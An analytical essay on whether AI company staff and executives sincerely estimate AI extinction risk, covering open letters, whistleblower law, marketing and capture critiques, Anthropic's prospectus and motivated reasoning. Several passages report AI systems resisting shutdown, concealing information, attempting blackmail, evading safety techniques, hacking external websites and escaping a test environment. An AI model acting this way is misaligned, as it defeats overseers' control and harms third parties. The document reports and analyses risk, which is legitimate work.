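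These colleagues mostly confirmed that people at AI companies are afraid, which is only half of Coxon's claim. None of their posts named an executive who had given a journalist a lower estimate than they gave in private. Softer wording also doesn't necessarily mean a lower estimate. An executive who tells a reporter that AI poses "serious risks" and tells a friend that it might kill everyone could have the same 15% estimate in mind both times. Coxon's account is good evidence that readers can't infer an executive's estimate from their tone, but weaker evidence that the published estimates are too low.

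The reaction to Hubinger's post shows why someone might soften their language. Axios reported that many people treated it as either a disastrous communications mistake or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear. Others attacked him for doing the work at all. Zeteo asked whether it wasn't his job to produce the missing safety plan, and asked Anna Wang whether she bore some personal responsibility for the mess. Employees who give a high estimate of the risk have to explain why they still work for the company, and they can avoid that by giving a lower one.

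The employees interviewed by Palisade accepted that cost and said their fear was sincere. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. SMARTmania reported that Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed, and that those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say. One of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, runs Palisade. The interviews are therefore no guide to the average employee's estimate of the risk, but they show that some people inside these companies have high estimates and will state them on camera.

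### What staff say anonymously

Anonymous surveys were a weak test of whether people understate the risk in public. Journalists' anonymous sources offer another test. In November 2026, Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. But in September, the BBC had spoken to anonymous staff who mocked the warnings of extinction.

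Both groups can be telling the truth, since these companies employ thousands of people. Neither result shows how common its view is, because alarmed people have more reason to approach a journalist, and a journalist writing about alarm has more reason to seek them out. Mills's sources had another reason to stay anonymous. They were describing unreleased models, and a company might fire someone for that whatever their opinion of the risk. The BBC's result suggests that people who aren't alarmed can face stigma too. By September so many people at Anthropic had publicly agreed with Coxon that a colleague who found the alarm silly might have preferred to say so anonymously.

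People also share stranger opinions in confidence. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews people in Silicon Valley's AI circles off the record, found some researchers who think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway. According to Qureshi, one person Sun met was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think that view is common inside the companies. But someone who holds it might give a high probability of humans losing control without meaning it as a warning.

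A better test would be to survey a random sample of staff in a way that hides each person's answer even from the pollster. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I think AI is more than 10% likely to cause human extinction". If the first half report 1.8 true statements on average and the second half 2.2, then about 40% of staff hold that view. If only 25% admit to it when asked directly, roughly 15% of staff are hiding it. A precise estimate requires a large sample, which a frontier developer with several thousand employees could provide.

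### Open letters in 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had important information about the risks of their systems and that the public could not rely on the companies to share it (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). They asked the companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

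On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The number of signers later reached about 1,400, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and included senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Jasmine Wang, a signer, guessed that 1,386 signers were about 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would mean a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Of those who did not sign, some presumably disagreed, some may have been afraid, and others may never have seen the letter.

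The number of signers grew about a hundredfold in two years. The companies also grew quickly, but much less than that, so speaking up had probably become less risky. Part of the reason is that OpenAI could dismiss four critics in 2024 far more easily than any company could dismiss a tenth of its staff in 2026. Senior people were also voicing doubts. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

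The second letter was also easier to sign. The signers in 2024 accused their employers of withholding information, while those in 2026 asked a government for help with a problem that affected every company. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for a slower pace within two months. Signers also did not have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, so someone who put it at 1% could sign as comfortably as someone who put it at 50%. The career and reputational risk of supporting caution seems to have fallen a good deal by the summer of 2026. The risk of criticising one's own employer may have fallen less, and the October dismissals may have raised it again at OpenAI.

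### Legal protection for people who report risks

The signers of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California has since filled part of the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are responding.

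These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Dev might qualify as a safety researcher, but Elena, who works on coding models, probably would not. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Members of the US Congress have proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover AI workers nationally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports employees considering coming forward, says that both SB 53 and the federal bill address concerns that Kokotajlo's case helped expose, though it can't trace a direct link between the case and either measure.

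Whistleblower protections do little for someone who just thinks the risk is high. SB 53 protects a researcher who tells the attorney general that a particular model keeps escaping its test environment. It probably would not protect one who posts online that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, because that is an opinion about the future and the researcher has told the public instead of an authority. The law also cannot make a promotion committee think well of researchers who are pessimistic about AI.

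### Where alarm helps a career

Sounding the alarm can also bring attention, respect and jobs. Coxon was a little-known researcher until he resigned, and the next day he was explaining his views on CNN. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, wrote that same week that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. OpenAI had just appointed him to its nonprofit's board, according to Ghaffary in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Greenblatt publicly urged an investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR later hired him.

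These people had expertise that would have been valuable anyway, and Christiano had been a prominent safety researcher for years, so alarm alone didn't get them their positions, but it evidently didn't disqualify them either. In parts of the safety community, a very low estimate may be more embarrassing than a high one, because colleagues who have devoted their careers to preventing a catastrophe may suspect that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% hasn't understood the arguments.

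Most employees of AI companies can't expect a board seat or a CNN interview for warning about AI risk, and their promotions are more likely to depend on someone who runs a product team than on someone who runs a safety charity. On balance, they probably face pressure to understate the risk. Those who hope to move into safety work may also have a reason to overstate it to potential employers. For example, an engineer who believes the risk is 10% might tell a manager it is 5% and a safety charity it is 20%.

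## Whether warnings about AI risk serve the companies that make them

Employees of AI companies have reason to play down the risk of AI if warnings about it hurt their employers' business. Many critics think these warnings help the companies commercially. If they are right, the heads of frontier developers have a motive to overstate the risk of catastrophe, and employees who give high estimates may just be repeating their company's position.

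### Advertising, regulatory capture and distraction

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur, says in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs have used the idea that a technology capable of destroying the world must be worth a lot to interest investors. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Goble (2026) reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that the investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, calls the recent warnings "hype and puffery".

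If warnings about AI risk are advertisements, they should impress investors, and companies should want their staff to repeat them. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, doesn't seem impressed. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), he is far less worried about the end of humanity than about ordinary failures, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. That seems to count against the advertising explanation, though a company might want its chief executive, rather than its engineers, to deliver the message. Warnings can still appeal to recruits. According to The State of AI, Jacob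 Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety.

Other critics allege regulatory capture, in which an industry turns rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. They say frontier developers frighten governments into passing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed for heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the largest laboratories are "creating a wall or a moat", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses them of wanting to be permanent gatekeepers, but grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

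Frontier developers have rivals they could benefit from shutting out. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, told the magazine that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are still commercially vulnerable.

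A company that warns about AI risk to capture regulation should support rules that weigh most on small competitors and resist rules that bind itself. The record is mixed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large companies publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *What could be more topical on the EAF* cites a critic who accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying to block or weaken regulation, which is roughly the opposite of using it to keep out competitors. But OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would hurt some of its cheapest rivals. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says the companies are writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from that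 agency.

This record is better evidence of which rules the companies want than of whether their executives fear a catastrophe. An executive who sincerely expects one might still prefer the safety rule that hurts a competitor.

A third group of critics thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as plagiarism and heavy water use. If they are right, companies should face less pressure over other harms when the public fears extinction. After Coxon's resignation, voters' attention to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to figures from the pollster David Shor that Mowshowitz quotes. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, and 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years. Fear of extinction had evidently not replaced fear of unemployment. It might still have reduced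 newspaper coverage of copyright, which a poll of voters wouldn't show.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that AI leaders want everyone to slow down because they are spending ruinous sums on a race nobody can win. That would be a good reason to want a truce, but Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both stressed that a slower pace would not mean investing less. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus included plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

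### Scott Alexander's three replies

Alexander argued in October 2026 that all the stories that treat warnings about AI risk as corporate plots are "clearly false". He said that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be incredibly dumb.

Appealing to outside experts is a good kind of argument. If a garage tells you that your brakes are failing, you may suspect it of wanting the work, but its motive hardly matters if three mechanics with nothing to gain agree. Alexander's main evidence is the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which over half the respondents, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

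Some of Alexander's examples are weaker. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award in 2018, was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until May 2023, as Alexander mentions a few sentences earlier. Hinton's warnings after he left weren't advertisements for Google, since he no longer had an employer to promote, but he still belongs with Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander lists as people who left OpenAI and then raised the alarm. People who quit partly to warn others are bound to be more worried than average. Bengio, an academic, is a better example.

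Independent experts also disagree with each other. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport writes that he and many other computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley don't believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. He guesses that Amodei and Altman hold something like a religious belief in a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it, and he doesn't accuse them of a sales trick.

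Alexander's reply shows that someone can reach a high estimate of AI risk without owning shares in an AI company, but it doesn't rule out that companies use the fear of AI to their advantage. Even if the danger is real, a large AI company might lobby for a law that allows only large companies to develop AI.

The history of Amodei's views is more convincing. In October 2013 he had a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organizations could cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown in September 2026 looks much like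 the plan he favoured nine years earlier, so it is hard to believe he made it up to sell shares.

Altman also warned about AI before he had an AI company, though not long before. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was founded that December with a mission of making AI safe, so a cynic could say that he was already preparing the company's pitch, which nobody can say about Amodei in 2013.

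Amodei was worried about AI risk eight years before Anthropic existed, so his stake in the company can't have caused the worry. But it might since have raised or lowered his estimate of the risk, or affected when he chooses to mention it.

The stock market's reaction to Amodei's essay of September 12 gives some support to Alexander's claim that a plot would be dumb. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in market value in the two days after the essay, as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Anthropic depends on investors to fund its computing, so frightening them weeks before a share sale would be a poor way to raise money. But shares recovered after Amodei and Altman reassured investors. The drop also doesn't rule out a plot, since a company could have planned one and misjudged how investors would react.

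### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission as part of a form called an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared the concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

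Anthropic warns in the filing that models might resist being shut down, conceal information or resort to something like blackmail. Models write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also says it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques. It adds that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

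The risk section is very long, even for a new technology company.

| Company and document | Pages on risk | Total pages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, draft of September 2026 | about 80 | 261 |
| Anthropic, public filing of October 2026 | 93 | 335 |
| SpaceX, prospectus of 2026 | about 38 | 277 |
| Uber, draft prospectus of 2019 | 48 | – |

The figures for Anthropic's draft and SpaceX come from Hindustan Times, those for the public filing from CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and those for Uber from Reuters' *Uber's wordy risk factors mix tedium and terror* (2019). Some of the length is normal. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Silicon Valley 150 Risk Factor Trends Report* (2021) found that technology companies have the longest risk sections and that these tend to shrink in the years after a listing. But SpaceX was also new to the market and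 owns an AI developer, xAI, and its risk section had less than half as many pages as Anthropic's.

Most of Anthropic's 93 pages cover matters like lawsuits, hackers, competitors and the company's dependence on a few large customers, rather than extinction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays the danger down "quite a lot".

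### Why securities law rewards listing risks

Under US law, a company selling shares must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. If its registration statement omits an important risk, investors who lose money can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Courts also tend to protect companies from liability for forecasts that were accompanied by specific warnings. Congress enacted a version of this protection in 1995. The statute excludes initial public offerings, but an older judge-made rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, can cover them.

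Adding a warning carries little legal risk. A federal court said in 2024 that successful fraud claims based on the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon", according to Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*.

Suppose a company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster that would lead its shareholders to sue for $20 billion, and a paragraph in its prospectus warning of the risk would defeat the suit. The paragraph takes a lawyer an afternoon to write and saves the company $20 million on average, so the company should include it even though it thinks the disaster very unlikely.

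Companies seem to respond to this incentive. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) found that in annual reports from 1996 to 2010, firms at greater risk of being sued wrote more about risk, after controlling for other factors. The gap narrowed but did not close after the SEC made such disclosures compulsory in 2005. The securities lawyer Deeken recalls hearing that a company was criticized in 1999 for listing about 35 risk factors, and found an average of 66 in a sample of more recent prospectuses. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has suggested a new legal protection to reduce the pressure to list "nearly every conceivable contingency", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*.

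Anthropic also had a legal reason to mention extinction in its prospectus. Amodei and Evan Hubinger had already given their estimates in public, so leaving the subject out would have been hard to defend in court. The filing therefore adds little to what they had said. Readers can't tell from the warning whether Anthropic was sincere, because a cynical company would also have included it to protect itself legally.

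The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more trust than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because Anthropic is legally liable for its contents. That seems only partly right, since liability discourages a company from hiding a risk it knows about but does much less to stop it from listing a risk it doesn't believe in.

The same reasoning counts against reading the filing as a sales pitch. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning even if it discouraged buyers, as it may have. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that retail investors who were paying attention had "every reason to question" whether a company with misbehaving models could grow as planned. Anthropic would also probably have said more about extinction if such warnings helped sell shares.

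### The political cost of Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company might face investigations, lose government contracts or have trouble getting visas for its staff, but it says it expects to keep speaking out.

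Anthropic had the same legal reason to include this risk factor as the others, whether or not it expected trouble. But evidence of hostility also exists outside the filing. President Trump called the AI leaders' concerns "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*, and he attacked Amodei personally in September.

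Anthropic's most expensive political fight is a weaker example of a company being punished for warning about AI risk. In February, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its principles, but it wasn't punishment for talking about extinction.

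### When a warning is evidence of sincere belief

A statement against interest is one that leaves the speaker worse off. People generally trust such statements more, and a likelihood ratio measures how much more. It is how often people who believe the statement would make it, divided by how often people who don't believe it would. Multiplying the prior odds that the speaker is sincere by this ratio gives the updated odds.

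Suppose you think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a chief executive believes AI might cause a catastrophe, and then the executive issues a public warning.

| Situation | Believers who warn | Non-believers who warn | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning is costly | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Warning is good for business | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Lawyers insist on the warning | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 | 21% |

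The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument about motives is over how much a warning reveals about an executive's beliefs. If critics are right that warnings benefit the companies, a warning reveals almost nothing. It is still not evidence of insincerity, because believers warn at least as often as non-believers in every row.

Silence is also evidence of what someone believes. When warning is against their interests, 40% of believers and 90% of non-believers say nothing, so silence multiplies the odds of belief by about 0.44, compared with 0.8 when warning is in their interests.

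Amodei's call for a slowdown probably lies somewhere between the first two rows. It angered the president and alarmed investors, but it also suited Anthropic's image as the careful laboratory. What a company does after a warning can be better evidence. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay and another six days after that. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A sincere company might take that position because rivals would overtake it if it stopped alone, but an insincere one might take it too, because it gives up very little by promising to stop if everybody else does.

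OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its systems escaped a secure test environment. The pause seems to reflect real concern, but OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to avoid another escape, since its agents had already broken into Australian government websites.

Even a warning that does the speaker great harm shows only that the speaker believes it, not that the risk is high. Readers also can't tell from it whether an executive puts the risk at 5% or 50%.

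### Executives who play the risk down

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears about AI, whereas we would expect them to spread fear of extinction if it helped technology companies in general. When asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as humans arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the frontier developers' fears a "distraction" in September 2026.

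One episode suggests that Mark Zuckerberg saw warnings about AI risk as bad for business. According to *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

A defender of the capture claim could reply that these companies have different interests from Anthropic's. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose from any slowdown, while a frontier developer might gain from rules that keep others out. These interests may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a public statement in 2023 calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, the same year Nadella said he wasn't worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio,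 runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried either.

Leaders of frontier developers have also become more reassuring at times, although the marketing theory implies that they should have kept raising alarm. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay on the future of AI in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei, by then a large shareholder in Anthropic, published a 14,000-word essay on how wonderful the world could be if AI goes well, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer". Both men warned of the danger again in 2026, and Altman said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

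These changes are consistent with the idea that leaders of growing companies face pressure from those companies to sound optimistic, until events make that difficult. They could also reflect an honest change of mind, since the chatbots of 2023 mostly followed instructions and the agents of 2026 broke into other companies' computers. Comparing a probability Amodei gave in 2013 with his recent estimate of 25% would be a better test of how his stake affected his views.

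Dismissals of AI risk deserve the same scrutiny as warnings. Suppose 80% of chip executives who think the risk is low would say so in public, and 60% of those who think it is high would also call it low. Huang's remark would then multiply the odds that he thinks the risk is low by only about 1.3. He may well mean it, though. Someone who has spent decades building a product can come to believe it is safe without intending to mislead anyone.

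## Motivated skepticism about unwelcome evidence

Carla, the engineer whose estimate fell from 20% to 2% over five years, reports her estimate honestly, but her job may have lowered it by changing how she judged the evidence.

### How fault-finding can mislead an honest researcher

Few people can decide to believe what suits them without having reasons for it. Kunda (1990) argues that people's goals affect how they look for those reasons. People who want to be accurate reason in the way they think most appropriate, while those who want a particular conclusion reason in the way most likely to lead to it. The latter can feel just as objective because they also have reasons for what they believe.

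Imagine that Carla reads 20 studies of whether AI models deceive their testers. Ten are alarming and ten are reassuring, and four in each group have a serious flaw. She closely checks only the alarming studies and discards the four flawed ones. That leaves her with six alarming studies and ten reassuring ones, while someone who had checked everything would have six of each. A colleague who went through her notes would find nothing wrong with them, because all her criticisms are correct and her mistake was to leave the reassuring studies unchecked.

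Scientists recognize this habit in themselves. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, write that researchers take results that confirm a hypothesis more or less at face value. When a result contradicts the hypothesis, they look for flaws in the study and recode the variables, and they reconsider the hypothesis only if that fails.

### Experiments on welcome and unwelcome results

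In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had people test their saliva with a paper strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Some participants believed the strip would change colour if they were ill, and others believed it would change colour if they were healthy. It was ordinary paper and never changed. Participants who took an unchanged strip as good news soon accepted the result. Those who took it as bad news waited longer and were more likely to test themselves again.

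Another of their experiments asked people to judge a student's intelligence from unflattering information on a stack of cards. As Decision Science News describes it, people who disliked the student turned over a few cards and stopped, while people who liked him kept going, hoping to find something nice to say.

These results can be explained without assuming bias. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so a surprising diagnosis deserves a second test. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people scrutinise arguments that conflict with what they already believe, and extra scrutiny is often sensible. If nine good studies agree and a tenth contradicts them, the tenth is the most likely to contain an error. To show that an interest distorts judgment, an experimenter has to give people an interest in one answer without giving them any prior reason to believe it.

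*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students negotiated an imaginary lawsuit in pairs. One student in each pair, chosen at random, played the plaintiff and sued the other for $100,000 over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages about the case, then guessed how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff, with a reward for being close. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree a settlement. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the students' results counted towards their course grades.

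In 26 of the pairs, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendants', a large gap compared with the judge's award of $30,560. Nine of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Their average gap was about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. The students had no history with the case and were assigned sides at random, so prior knowledge can't explain why plaintiffs and defendants read the same pages so differently.

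Experienced people seem to do this too. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study that found a similar bias in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively, as Carla does with her 20 studies.

The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, from 1995, some students learned which side they were on before reading the case and others only afterwards. Pairs who learned beforehand settled less often, which suggests that the bias arises while people read the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. They found a much smaller effect in the same direction, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.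 They still call the replication successful, partly because the students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements, but that seems a little generous. The experiments make it plausible that an interest shifts what people believe, but the original numbers are a poor guide to how much it would shift an AI researcher's beliefs.

### How a small bias adds up

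Felix, a researcher at a frontier developer, starts with a 10% estimate (odds of 1 to 9) that AI will cause a catastrophe. He reads an alarming finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Then he reads an equally strong reassuring finding, with a ratio of 1/3. If he weighs both fairly, the alarming finding raises his estimate to 25% and the reassuring one brings it back to 10%.

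But suppose Felix looks harder for flaws in the alarming finding and gives it only half its proper weight. He adds only 0.55 to his log-odds, when he should add ln 3 (about 1.10), and then subtracts the full 1.10 for the reassuring finding. His log-odds fall by 0.55, which multiplies his odds by about 0.58 and lowers his estimate to 6%.

Gita, a safety researcher, also starts at 10% but gives half weight to the reassuring findings. The table shows how the estimates of all three kinds of reader change as they see more pairs of findings like these.

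| Pairs of findings read | Fair reader | Felix | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% | 37% |

After six findings that should have changed nobody's mind, Felix puts the risk at 2% and Gita puts it at 37%. Neither has ignored a finding, and both would say they had followed the evidence. Each new pair of findings widens their disagreement, though people often hope that more research will settle the disagreement about AI risk.

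An alarming finding still raises Felix's estimate, but by less than it should. If he read only alarming findings, he would need four of them to reach 50%, while a fair reader would need two. This kind of motivated skepticism delays a change of mind, and it can steadily lower an estimate only when the evidence is mixed.

### What bankers did with their own homes

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people assumed that the bankers who had turned mortgages into securities had known house prices would crash. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. A banker who privately expected a crash might keep selling mortgage securities for the bonus, but would have good reason not to buy a second house.

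Researchers took the names of 400 midlevel managers from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006 and traced their homes through public records. For comparison, they also traced the homes of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. If the managers had seen the housing crash coming, they should have sold more homes than the others between 2004 and 2006, or at least bought fewer.

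They did neither. In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. From 2000 to 2010, the managers' buying and selling earned them 2.7 percentage points less than the analysts' did, with each group's result measured against keeping the homes it started with. Managers whose firms sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those whose firms bought them, although people usually suspect the sellers of knowing the truth.

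Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy", because some investors who bet against the housing market bought mansions anyway. A rich person may want a big house whatever it will be worth in three years. Cheng and colleagues' partial answer is that the analysts worked for similar firms and also had good years, yet bought less. The managers' second homes were also more often condominiums, which suggests they meant to rent some out. But public records do not show a person's whole finances, and some managers may have protected themselves in other ways.

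The managers could also have been dishonest about particular securities but honest about the housing market. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called mortgage securities garbage. Someone who knew that a bundle of loans was bad could still believe that house prices across the country would keep rising. Similarly, an engineer could hide a model's bad behaviour from customers and sincerely believe that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

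The study suggests that most of these managers were not lying about the housing market, but it can't show why they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues say that badly designed incentives may have distorted the managers' beliefs, but that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might also have missed the bubble. In the Tuck School of Business's *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests asking whether bankers "got caught up in the hype of the bubble" and so missed the warning signs.

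The same test would be hard to run on people who build AI. A banker who expected a crash could sell their home and rent, but an engineer who expects human extinction can't protect themselves by moving their money. Saving for a pension is also weak evidence that an engineer thinks the risk is low, since even someone who puts it at 20% will probably need one.

### Yoshua Bengio's account

Yoshua Bengio has described his own resistance in unusual detail. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the arguments but still believed that AI research was good for the world. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he describes himself as "looking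 the other way" about catastrophe.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was too impressed to dismiss it. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He changed his mind only after strong evidence had repeatedly pointed the same way.

Bengio attributes his resistance mainly to self-image. Most people want to think their work does good, and find it painful to consider that it may have done great harm. Salary plays little part in his account because he was a university professor. If many researchers feel as he did, academics who helped build the field may also underestimate the risk, and comparing them with industry researchers would not reveal this bias.

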